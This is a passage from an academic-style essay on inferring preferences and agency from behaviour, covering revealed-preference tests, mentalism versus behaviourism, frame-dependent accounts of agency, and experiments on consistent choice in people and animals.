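αa = (1 − α)b.

If the agent switches at α = 0.25, then 0.25a = 0.75b, so it acts as though the first treatment were three times as effective as the second. But if side effects made a cure from the second treatment only a third as valuable, the right-hand side would be 0.75b × 1/3 = 0.25b, and the same switch would imply that the agent considered the treatments equally effective. We need to know the agent's utility to tell these two beliefs apart, as with the tickets on the weather.

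Richens and Everitt's theorem extends this method to networks of causes and effects. The tester can change individual variables or hide some of them from the agent, and tells the agent about each change. If the agent always responds optimally, the tester can work out from its choices exactly which variables affect which, and with what probabilities, at least for everything relevant to the agent's utility. This holds for almost all networks. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the error in the recovered model is roughly proportional to the shortfall.

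The theorem assumes that the agent's decisions don't affect the variables that determine its success, and that we can test it as often as we like. Levine's survey lists the number of tests an experimenter would need in practice as an open problem. A later result by Richens, Everitt and David Abel covers agents that pursue goals with many steps. If an agent can handle goals made up of n sub-goals in sequence, the error in our estimate of each transition probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of sub-goals halves the error. Again, we have to know what goal the agent is pursuing.

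### Are preferences in the mind or in the choices?

One response to these ambiguities is to deny that there was anything more to discover. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in 2008 for a "mindless economics", in which two theories that predict the same choices are the same theory. On this view, the woman with the tickets has no true probability for rain that we failed to find, and the office worker's three pairs are just different ways of writing down that she eats cake and refuses fruit. This is a form of behaviourism. Mentalists, by contrast, think that preferences and beliefs are real states of mind, distinct from the choices they cause. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, for example, takes a preference to be a judgement that one option is better than another, all things considered.

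Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend mentalism by distinguishing the evidence for a theory from what the theory is about. Archaeologists study broken pots to learn how people lived, and physicists inferred the existence of electrons from their traces. Economists could likewise accept only choices as evidence and still believe that preferences are real. Calling a preference "revealed" suggests that the choice is evidence of something else. Dietrich and List argue that the best theories of human decisions refer to preferences and beliefs, and that scientists normally treat whatever their best theories refer to as real unless they have reason to doubt the theories.

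They also think the dispute matters in practice. Sen's polite guest might be following a rule of etiquette, hoping for approval, or acting on complicated preferences about apples in particular company. All three explanations fit what she does at dinner, but they may make different predictions about how she would explain herself or behave elsewhere. For example, a guest who only wants approval might take the largest apple when nobody is looking. *Realism and representations in decision theory* similarly argues that, in ambiguous cases like the weather example, two accounts can lead to the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent.

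Dietrich and List identify mental states mainly by the role they play, such as motivating action. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* objects that this position is less distinct from behaviourism than it seems, because claims about such roles reduce to claims about how an agent would respond to different inputs, which a behaviourist could accept. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that even people who want to explain choices by everyday beliefs and desires should treat the preferences in decision theory as patterns of choice. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, prefers the mentalistic interpretation for describing what agents do, but thinks we can't do without the behaviouristic one for saying what they ought to do.

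Grace's argument that incoherent agents have a reason to reform depends on something like mentalism, because if an agent's preferences were only a summary of its choices, it could hardly fail to get what it wanted. But if mentalism is true, someone who sees only its choices may not know whether the agent is getting what it wants.

He could look for other evidence. Dietrich and List see no reason to exclude what people say about themselves, or measurements of their bodies and brains. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only what we can infer from a policy. Looking inside would help most with a simple machine. If a robot's program contained a list of rewards and a procedure that picks the highest, we could read the list, change a number and see whether the robot's behaviour changed. With a planner that ignored the rewards, the behaviour would stay the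 same.

A person contains no such list. The office worker could say she wishes she ate less cake, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change even with the order of the questions. A brain scan might show one process that responds to the sight of cake and another that holds her back. We would still have to decide whether the first is part of what she wants or gets in the way of it. Dietrich and List, who favour using more kinds of evidence, don't expect neuroscience to replace explanations based on preferences and beliefs, because they think such explanations describe people at a different level from the workings of the brain.

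## Which physical systems have preferences, and does the answer depend on the description?

The office worker clearly has preferences, whether preferences are states of mind or patterns of choice. It is less clear whether a thermostat, a company or a bacterium does. The VNM axioms can't settle this, because they only define consistency for systems that already have preferences.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we are justified in saying a system has beliefs and desires when this helps us predict its behaviour. We can predict what an object will do from the laws of physics and the arrangement of its parts, which Dennett called the physical stance. Or we can treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. He called this the intentional stance.

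*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so it is easier to use Newton's laws. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating" and the goal "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally simple. The intentional stance is much more convenient for a game-playing computer, as in Fernandez's example of the chess program. A mechanical description of AlphaGo's neural network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

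Orseau and colleagues point out that the usefulness of each stance depends on the observer's background knowledge and how efficiently she can apply it. Someone who could run AlphaGo's network in her head would not need to know that it was trying to win in order to predict its moves. If having preferences just means being easier to predict when we assume a goal, the same computer could have preferences relative to us but not relative to her.

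### Four choices an observer has to make

Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that the problem goes beyond usefulness. They take four conditions for agency from earlier work in philosophy and biology. An agent must be separate from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adjust what it does in pursuit of that goal. To apply each condition, an observer has to make a choice that the system doesn't determine. They call the set of four choices a reference frame.

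Anyone describing a system has to draw a boundary around it. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on how the person is using it. In a learning program that uses a neural network, the agent could be the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers. The choice of boundary can even change which policy is best.

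Where we draw a system's boundary also affects whether it looks coherent. Suppose a couple share a thermostat. Whenever he turns it up to 22°, she turns it down to 18°, and he turns it up again. If we treat the household as one system, it keeps paying for heat and wasting it, like the trader who paid to get her own apple back. If we treat the couple as two systems, he consistently prefers a warm room and she consistently prefers a cool one.

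The observer also needs to know where an action comes from. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the energy comes from the ball and its operator, even though we could describe falling as the wall's action. A bird that flaps its wings seems to be the source of its own movement. To make this distinction exact, we need a causal model, and the result depends on which variables we include in it.

Anyone who attributes preferences to a physical system needs a standard for what counts as a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° behaves as if it wanted the room to be at 20°. We could also say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. Most people would dismiss these goals as meaningless, but they need a principle for doing so. One candidate is a preference for simple goals, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that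 simplicity alone can't identify what an agent wants.

The last choice is what counts as adaptation. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room gets cold, so its output changes with its input. But it always responds to the same temperature in the same way. Abel and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that any policy can count as adaptive or not, depending on which changes in behaviour we consider meaningful.

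The paper describes its argument as purely philosophical and gives neither a mathematical definition of a reference frame nor a formal proof. The argument also has a gap, because the overall verdict may not depend on a choice even if each condition does. For example, we could choose whether to count a wall as separate from the house, but if no reasonable frame makes the wall the source of its own fall, it isn't an agent in any of them. The paper also calls the choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than saying that someone has to make them. It leaves open how to choose a frame, but suggests that the best one might be the one that predicts or explains most.

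### Which variables go into the model?

For the claim about causes, Abel and colleagues rely on *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A company that sets prices to maximise its profit would set different ones if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe would stay the same size if we widened the pipe, so it is not an agent.

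We can test for this by experiment. In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

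0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it goes left, with probability 0.3. Now we put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and give the mouse time to learn this. The two probabilities change places, so a mouse that wants the cheese will start going left. One that still goes right every time gives us no reason to think that it was going right for the cheese.

A further experiment distinguishes what the mouse wants from how it gets it. If we make its chance of getting cheese the same wherever it stands, it will no longer respond to changes in the ice. We can conclude that it cared about its position only because of the cheese.

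Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into an algorithm. It takes a set of variables and the results of experiments on them, and returns a diagram of which variables are decisions and which are the aims of those decisions. They prove that the diagram is correct under certain assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally. But someone has to choose the variables first. In their example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer is built from it, and its readings are either correct or not. Three modellers who record different parts of this process get different answers.

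| Variables in the model | Decision | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

None of the three models is wrong. Somebody chose a blueprint to get a thermometer, and wanted the thermometer for its correct readings. But the thermometer is neither a decision nor an aim in the first model, while it is a decision in one of the other two and an aim in the other.

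A different choice of variables can also add or remove an agent. If we rewire a heater to cool the room, a thermostat already on the wall will carry on as before, so by this definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, many trained machines have stopped learning and won't adapt when their actions start having different effects, but training them again would produce different policies. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

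In another of their examples, the number of agents depends on how detailed the model is. Some learning programs consist of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward each action will bring. The actor takes the action with the highest estimate, and the critic tries to make its estimates match the actual rewards. A model that includes the estimates contains two agents, neither of which is trying to get a high reward. Leaving out the estimates gives a coarser model with a single agent that is trying to get a high reward. They regard both models as accurate descriptions of the program.

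The algorithm's results also depend on which variables we label as "mechanisms", meaning settings that govern how other variables behave, such as how slippery the ice is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* objects that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. We can write essentially the same model of a mouse and its cheese with or without these labels, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the version that has them.

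### How probable is it that something is an agent?

Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer and try to calculate it for a given one. Their observer compares two kinds of explanation. A "device" reacts to its circumstances by a rule, while an "agent" chooses actions that serve a goal. Before seeing anything, she considers the two equally likely. She then works out how probable the observed moves would be if the system were an agent, M_g, and if it were a device, M_d. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that it is an agent is

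P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

To calculate M_g, she takes each goal in turn and assumes that the agent makes the best move for that goal except when it errs, which it does at some unknown rate. All rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely beforehand. If there are A possible moves, exactly one of them is best at each step, and the agent made the best move on k out of T steps, then averaging over the error rates gives

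[1/(A − 1)]^(T − k) × 1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, k)],

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. M_g is the average of this quantity over the goals.

To calculate M_d, she sorts the steps into contexts, such as "there is a wall ahead and the last move was up". A device has fixed probabilities for its moves in each context, which she doesn't know. If n(c) steps fell in context c, and the device made move i on n(c, i) of them, averaging over all possible probabilities gives

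M_d = Π (A − 1)! × [Π n(c, i)!] / (n(c) + A − 1)!,

where the outer product runs over the contexts and the inner one over the moves.

They tested this on an object that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. A context was the object's last move and what lay in front of it. This gives 24 contexts, and about 280 trillion possible devices that always do the same thing in the same context. The table shows −ln M_d and −ln M_g for six paths, where a lower number means a better explanation.

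| What the object did | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Set off towards one balloon, then went to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

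The object that went straight to the magenta balloon has a difference of 6.85, which corresponds to odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of "agent". The object that took the long way round also counts as an agent, because the blue balloon was so hard to reach that an aimless device would probably not have found it. Neither explanation fits random movement well, and the observer ends up 92% confident that she is watching a device.

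These verdicts agree with what most people would say, but the one about the object that changed direction depends heavily on whether the observer thinks agents can switch goals. The figure for an agent is 30.3 if agents may occasionally do so. If they have to keep the same goal throughout, it is 92.1, far worse than the 64.5 for a device. So the same path is overwhelming evidence for an agent under the first assumption and for a device under the second.

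The way she sorts steps into contexts matters too, as we can see from a case simpler than any of theirs. An object in a narrow corridor can try to move up, down, left or right. The red balloon is at the right-hand end, and the other three are at the left-hand end. The object moves right four times. Every move was the best one for reaching the red balloon and a mistake for reaching any of the others. The formula gives 1/5 for the red balloon and (1/3)⁴ × 1/5 = 1/405 for each of the others, so

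M_g = 1/4 × (1/5 + 3/405) = 7/135, or about 0.052.

Suppose that one observer notes only that the way ahead was clear and that the last move was to the right. All four steps then belong to one context, and M_d = 3! × 4!/7! = 1/35, or about 0.029. Another observer also notes which square the object was on. This gives four contexts with one step in each, and M_d = (1/4)⁴ = 1/256, or about 0.004. The first observer gives a probability of 0.052/(0.052 + 0.029), or about 0.64, that the object is an agent, and the second gives about 0.93. The second is more confident because four identical moves in one context could be partly explained by a habit, whereas in four contexts a device would have needed a separate rule for each square, and all four rules would have had to lead to the red balloon by chance.

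The observers disagree less if the corridor is longer. After 20 moves to the right, the first observer's probability has risen to about 0.95, and the second's is almost 1. But they would reach the same conclusion about a ball that makes the same moves by rolling down a sloping corridor.

Kenton and colleagues raise this objection with the rock in the pipe. A method based only on what a system actually does can mistake accidental success for the pursuit of a goal. We could tell the ball from an agent by moving the red balloon to the other end and seeing whether the ball turned round. Kenton and colleagues also object that behaviour can be too simple for the comparison to work. After one step in the corridor, both observers would give a probability of exactly 0.5, because that step is equally likely under either explanation.

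The possible devices and goals are harder to choose for a real system than for a grid with four balloons. Orseau and colleagues suggest considering every device that a computer could simulate, and giving less weight to those that need longer programs. But a program that simulates an agent pursuing a goal also counts as a device. It is longer than a description of the goal only by the length of a general planning program, so "device" can never be a much worse explanation than "agent". They therefore consider also penalising devices for computing time, because planning takes a lot of it. If agents aren't penalised for that time, however, everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest giving complicated goals less weight, for example by counting their length twice. We can't determine from the observed behaviour whether twice is the right amount.

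### Utility functions for patterns in a grid

Orseau and colleagues assume that someone has already picked out the system and its inputs and outputs. In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2015) tries to avoid this assumption. He models the world as a cellular automaton, a set of cells that each have one of a few states, such as on or off, and all update together at each time step according to a fixed rule. The rule isn't defined in terms of agents, though some patterns of cells may look as if they are doing something. Oesterheld therefore considers every pattern on every finite set of cells at every time step, and calculates what preferences each might have.

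Let str@i be the event that a particular pattern exists at time step i, and let u be a utility function that gives a value to every possible history of the automaton. By Bayes' theorem,

P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) × P(u) / P(str@i).

The left-hand side is the probability that the pattern's goal is to maximise u. Oesterheld interprets P(str@i | u) as the probability that somebody who wanted to maximise u, and was choosing a pattern to put in that place at that time, would have chosen this one.

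This explains why we don't usually think things want to increase disorder, although nearly everything does increase it. Suppose there are 1,000 possible patterns, of which 900 increase disorder and ten copy themselves, and the pattern we observe does both. Someone who wanted disorder and picked at random from the patterns that increase it would have chosen this one with probability 1/900. Someone who wanted copies and picked at random from the patterns that copy themselves would have chosen it with probability 1/10. If the two goals are equally plausible beforehand and we consider no others, the odds are 90 to 1 that the pattern's goal is to copy itself.

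An observer who initially considered disorder 90 times as plausible a goal would be undecided, so the conclusion depends heavily on the prior P(u). Oesterheld suggests assigning lower priors to utility functions that take longer to describe, which counts against functions tailored to fit one pattern, but he accepts that the priors are ultimately subjective. Decision theorists also disagree about what a rational agent would choose, and P(str@i | u) depends on that.

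He wanted these probabilities for an ethical theory, preference utilitarianism, which tells us to satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. If h is the actual history of the automaton, a pattern's welfare is

Σ P(u | str@i) u(h),

where the sum runs over all utility functions. The best history is the one with the highest total welfare for all patterns. Oesterheld hopes that meaningless patterns will get high probabilities only for constant utility functions, which value every history equally and so make no difference to the comparison. He can't check this, because nobody can compute the sums, even for a simulated automaton. He also warns that trivial patterns with trivial preferences might dominate the total.

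Oesterheld admits that these probabilities don't describe a hidden fact. They differ in this way from a doctor's estimate that a patient has a 90% chance of having a disease, since the patient either has it or doesn't, and doctors who disagree can do more tests. Here there is only the pattern of cells, and both observers can already see all of it. We only imagine that it has a true utility function, which we try to infer. If the observers start from different priors, neither has made a mistake about the pattern.

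### Could agency be a property of the system alone?

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object to Abel and colleagues' view that agency depends on a frame of reference. They argue that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective, not an objective feature of any system. They also distrust behaviour as evidence, because the best poker player at the table may lose with bad cards, and an onlooker who saw only the result would underestimate her.

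They propose sorting systems into three classes by how they process information. Class I systems react without memory, and apart from random noise we could work out their input from their output. Class II systems have an internal state or transform their input irreversibly, but the rule they follow never changes. In Class III systems, the rule changes as a result of what the system has done. They argue that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are.

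Kagan and colleagues mean this to exclude thermostats, but they have trouble classifying them. They put ordinary on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II. By their own test, the ordinary ones belong in Class II too, because knowing only that the heating is on doesn't tell us whether the room is at 12° or 17°.

The line between Class II and Class III has the same problem as adaptation in Abel and colleagues' argument. Some thermostats learn when a family gets up and change their heating schedule to match. We can describe such a thermostat as changing its rule, or as following one fixed rule, the learning program, which takes all the previous mornings into account. Kagan and colleagues could reply that something inside the thermostat really changes. But the memories of Class II systems change too, so someone still has to decide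 which internal changes are changes of rule.

### Does depending on a frame mean that anything goes?

The term "reference frame" comes from physics, where an answer can depend on the frame without being arbitrary. A train passenger is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Her speed has a definite value in each frame, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one value into the other. Agency would depend on the frame in the same way if each frame gave a definite answer and we could convert between frames.

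Rovelli (2020), in *Agency in Physics*, gives a reason to think that whether something is an agent depends on both the description and the facts. He argues that we call something an agent when we ignore the physical causes of what it does. If we are studying only the surface of the Moon, a meteorite that hits it is an agent in a broad sense, because we take its arrival as given. An astronomer who calculates the meteorite's orbit doesn't need to treat it as an agent.

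But physics limits what an agent can do in any such description. For Rovelli, an agent in the fuller sense selects one of N alternatives that lead to visibly different futures. This produces log₂N bits of information, which requires an increase in entropy. His simplest model is a hot object that occasionally touches one of N cooler ones and warms it up. Without a temperature difference, the object can't select anything. Few people would say that the hot object prefers the one it warms, so Rovelli's limit applies to choosing in general and can't be used to determine which systems have preferences.

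*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) covers when we can convert between frames in causal models. The researchers start with a detailed model, a coarse model, and a way of translating each change we might make to the detailed model into a change to the coarse one. The coarse model is valid if we get the same prediction whether we make the change in the detailed model and translate the result, or translate the change and make it in the coarse model. They prove that this holds for a simple version of the actor and critic. The two-agent and one-agent descriptions are therefore both right, just as both speeds of the train passenger are.

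They also try to exclude empty descriptions. In their framework, a variable is an agent if it responds rationally to some utility function, whatever happens in the rest of the model. Every variable passes this test if the utility function is constant, which is Ngo's loophole of indifference again. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it follows different policies in at least two situations. Shah's twitching robot fails this condition because it twitches whatever we change around it, and the rock in the pipe fails it too.

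The condition is still easy to meet. Suppose replacing the heater damages the thermostat's wiring, so that the thermostat behaves differently from then on. A constant utility function makes both its old and new policies rational, so the thermostat counts as a non-trivial agent. To exclude cases like this, we would have to require that the change in policy serves the utility function. The condition also counts unconditional honesty as trivial, much as a preference for short explanations counted against such honesty.

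Jørgensen and colleagues prove that redescribing a system can't always make it an agent. If no part of a system ever changes its policy in response to the rest of the world, then no valid coarse model makes the whole a non-trivial agent, as long as the model distinguishes all the circumstances that the decision depends on. Without this condition, a fixed rule can look like a changing one. For example, an observer who records only the season might think that a thermostat's rule had changed when the winter was colder than usual.

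*Measuring Goal-Directedness* shows a similar link between frames. If an agent can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, its behaviour will look at least as goal-directed when we measure it by tomorrow's events as by next week's. We can therefore find evidence that it is aiming at something without guessing exactly how far ahead it is aiming. But the paper also shows how much the score depends on which goal we have in mind. An agent on a small grid followed the best policy for reaching a target area. It scored 37.8 for pursuing the target when the target was one square, but 18.9 when it was four squares, because more policies reach a large target by accident. Measured against the utility function that best fitted its behaviour, the agent scored about 35 even with the large target, because it always went to the nearest squares and so looked as if it wanted only those. The paper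 recommends treating such scores as the evidence of goal-directedness that a particular set of variables provides.

Some frames also predict better than others, which was Dennett's original test. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. Each citizen had the utility function

U = aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country, Q is the total for all five, and a, b and d differ from person to person. The experimenters then reduced a for some citizens, as a tax on pollution might. They tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent with a utility function of the same form, and compared the results with a forecast that nothing would change.

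How well this worked depended on the voting system. Treating countries as agents reduced the error, compared with the forecast of no change, by 95.0% under a system that charges voters for the effect of their votes on others, and by 88.6% when each country adopted the median vote. But when each country let one randomly chosen citizen decide, it increased the error by 9.3%. This last case is harder partly because nobody can predict who will be chosen, and even the forecast of no change had nearly four times as much error as under the other systems.

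The simulation is only an illustration, and its designers chose a convenient form for the countries' utility functions. But the citizens maximised expected utility under all three voting systems, while their countries behaved like expected utility maximisers under only two. An observer can choose to describe a country as an agent, but that choice doesn't determine how well the description predicts the country's behaviour.

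## What do tests of consistent choice in people and animals show?

People, and at least some animals, choose much more consistently than they would at random. Researchers can measure this because they decide beforehand what the outcomes are and assume that tastes stay the same from one choice to the next. When a subject fails the test, either its preferences are incoherent or one of these assumptions is false, and we can't tell which from the choices alone.

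### Two shopping trips

Economists usually test coherence by looking at purchases. Suppose a shopper finds apples at $1 and oranges at $2, and buys one apple and two oranges. On her next trip, apples cost $2 and oranges $1, and she buys two apples and one orange. On each trip she spent $5, when the fruit she bought on the other trip would have cost $4.

On the first trip, she could have bought the second bundle and had a dollar left for more fruit. She didn't, so she seems to prefer the first bundle. By the same reasoning, her second trip shows that she prefers the second bundle.

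A bundle is directly revealed preferred to another if a shopper bought it when the other would have cost no more. Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, two different bundles cannot each be directly revealed preferred to the other. The generalised axiom, or GARP, also covers chains. If she bought x when she could have afforded y, and y when she could have afforded z, then x is revealed preferred to z, and she must never buy z when x would have cost less. Crawford and Tian (2026) note in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that the weak axiom is enough when there are only two goods. With three or more, purchases can form a longer cycle even though no two of them conflict.

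The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function explains it. More precisely, there is then a continuous, concave and increasing function for which every purchase was the best the shopper could afford. Both conditions are also equivalent to a third, which a computer can check. There must be a number Uᵢ for each purchase and a positive number λᵢ such that, for every pair of purchases,

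Uᵢ ≤ Uⱼ + λⱼ × (cost of bundle i − cost of bundle j, both at the prices of trip j).

Here Uᵢ is the utility of bundle i, and λⱼ is roughly what an extra dollar was worth on trip j. For our shopper, the conditions are

U₁ ≤ U₂ − λ₂,

U₂ ≤ U₁ − λ₁.

Adding the inequalities gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible because both numbers are positive. So no increasing utility function over apples and oranges explains her purchases. The test doesn't involve probabilities, so a shopper who passes it might still violate independence.

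A shopper fails GARP whether she wastes a cent or half her money. Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious the failure is. We choose a number e between 0 and 1, and count the bundle she bought as revealed preferred to another only if the other would have cost at most e times what she spent. The index is the largest e at which the conflicts disappear. In our example, the alternative cost 4/5 of what she spent each time, so the index is 0.8. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends interpreting the index as a measure of wasted money, here up to a fifth of her budget.

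Another measure treats her as a money pump. A trader could buy the first bundle for $4 at the second trip's prices and sell it to her for $5 on the first trip. If he also bought the second bundle at the first trip's prices and sold it to her on the second trip, his total profit would be $2. He would need to know both sets of prices and be able to trade at both. She would still have bought the same fruit for the same money.

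### Monday's apples and Tuesday's apples

Suppose that the first trip was on a Monday and the second on a Tuesday. If we treat Monday's apples and Tuesday's apples as different goods, and do the same for oranges, the conflict vanishes. Nobody was selling Tuesday's apples on Monday, so she never turned down one bundle for the other. Her purchases maximise this utility function:

ln(Monday's apples) + 4 ln(Monday's oranges) + 4 ln(Tuesday's apples) + ln(Tuesday's oranges).

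With $5 to spend each day, she should spend a fifth on apples on Monday and four fifths on Tuesday, which is what she did. Perhaps she was making marmalade on Monday and an apple pie on Tuesday. We could date the goods in any list of purchases made on different days, so GARP rules out nothing when applied to dated goods.

An economist who calls the shopper incoherent has to assume that an apple is the same good on both days, that her tastes didn't change, and that nothing else she cares about differed between the trips. He also has to assume that she always wants more, which rules out the loophole of indifference that Ngo describes.

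### How often would a random chooser pass?

Passing a test means little if almost everybody would pass it by chance. A test's power is its ability to detect choosers who aren't maximising anything, and researchers usually estimate it by how often random choices would fail.

Our shopper's two trips are a weak test of consistency, because random choices would usually pass. Suppose she could buy fractions of a fruit and split $5 at random between apples and oranges on each trip. Her choices would conflict only if she bought fewer than 5/3 apples on Monday and fewer than 5/3 oranges on Tuesday. Each has a probability of 1/3, so she would fail one time in nine.

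Tests on animals can have the same weakness. In *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, researchers measured how long female fish spent near each of two males, for every pair from a set of three. Three comparisons have 2³ = 8 possible results, and six of them are transitive. A fish that chose at random would therefore look transitive 75% of the time, so the researchers had to check whether their fish were transitive more often than that.

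A test is harder to pass when it includes more comparisons between the same options, but easier when it distinguishes more goods. Crawford and Tian prove that, for a fixed number of purchases, the share of random choices that violate GARP shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows, as long as relative prices keep varying by moderate amounts. To violate GARP, a shopper must spend heavily on goods that are unusually expensive at the time, as ours did, and someone who spreads her money at random over many goods will rarely do this.

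In one simulation, random shoppers faced prices that varied about as much as those in grocery records from the Denver area. With ten purchases and nine goods, more than 90% of random choices passed the consistency test. With 24 goods, 99.96% passed. Increasing the number of purchases made the test only slightly harder to pass. With 50 purchases, the pass rate still reached 95% at 20 goods.

An economist can recover some of the test's power to detect random choices by assuming that the goods fall into groups, and that a shopper's preferences within a group don't depend on what she buys from the others. When Crawford and Tian divided the 24 goods into six groups of four, at most 7% of random choices passed. When utility also had to be a sum over the groups, 0.5% passed. But a shopper with consistent preferences can fail these tests if buying bread makes her want more butter and the two are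 in different groups.

### Twenty-five choices by 1,182 people

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) ran a much more powerful test on 1,182 adults in the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between a blue account and a red one. The computer then picked one account with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. The exchange rate between the accounts changed every round, so gaining a point in blue might mean giving up two points in red in one round and half a point in the next. At the end, the participant received the earnings from one randomly chosen round, at four points to the euro.

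The average efficiency index was 0.881, so removing a person's violations required shrinking the budgets by about 12% on average. Choi and colleagues compared this with 25,000 simulated people who chose at random. All of the simulated people violated GARP, and their average index was 0.659. More than half of the real participants scored above 0.925, compared with about 5% of the simulated people, but only 22.8% of the real participants had no violations at all.

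Besides stable tastes, the test assumes that points in an account are the same good in every round. This is fairly plausible because participants learned nothing about their winnings until the end and only one round paid out, so nobody had a reason to choose differently because of earlier winnings. Even so, Choi and colleagues list several possible causes of a violation, including slips, simplified rules of thumb, and unobserved factors that changed a person's preferences between rounds. In the last case, every choice could have been the best one at the time, and the violation would refute the assumption of stable tastes.

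Passing also depends on what the experimenters count as a good. Someone who puts every point in the blue account, whatever the exchange rate, gets a perfect score because she maximises the number of blue points. Since the accounts are equally likely to pay, she often gives up red points that would have been worth more. To catch this, the researchers added a copy of each participant's choices with the colours swapped and calculated the index again. The average fell from 0.881 to 0.733. The second test is stricter because it assumes that people don't care about the colour of an account, which is surely true of nearly everyone but isn't part of GARP.

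Among households with similar incomes, education and family circumstances, those that scored one standard deviation higher on the index had 15–19% more wealth. This doesn't show that inconsistency made anyone poorer, since careful people may both score well and save more. But the link would be hard to explain if the violations were only harmless changes of taste.

### Gambles that seem to go in a circle

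In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky set out to produce intransitive choices. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 (gamble a) to an 11/24 chance of $4.00 (gamble e). From each gamble to the next, the prize fell by 25 cents and the chance of winning rose by 1/24. The cards showed the prizes in figures but the chances only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize. He expected the difference in chances between gambles far apart to be too obvious to ignore.

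Tversky screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each student chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. People often vary when they face the same choice again, so Tversky counted a student as preferring whichever gamble they chose more than half the time. Six of the eight had circular preferences, and Tversky considered the result statistically significant for five. One student, for example, chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Another student explained that he took the higher prize when the chances of winning were close and the better chance when they were far apart. When asked whether this could make his choices intransitive, he said he did not think so but was not sure.

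Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), objected that a person's majority choices can form a cycle even if their preferences never do. They imagine a professor who always meets her student at whichever of three places is closest. On Mondays she teaches beside the alumni centre, and ranks the places alumni centre, library, café. On Wednesdays her ranking is library, café, alumni centre, and on Fridays it is café, alumni centre, library. Over the term, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the café, and the café over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. By Tversky's definition she is intransitive, although her ranking is transitive every day.

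They therefore allowed a person's ranking to change between choices, but required it to be transitive each time. This still excludes some behaviour. If someone ranks A above B 90% of the time and B above C 90% of the time, then she does both at least 80% of the time, and must then rank A above C. In general,

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

Tversky's student with the 85% figures broke this rule. The student chose a over d 45% of the time, d over e 85% and a over e 15%, and 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15. But 20 choices per pair is a small sample, so chance could easily have produced all of this student's violations. Only one of the eight students broke the rule by a statistically significant amount.

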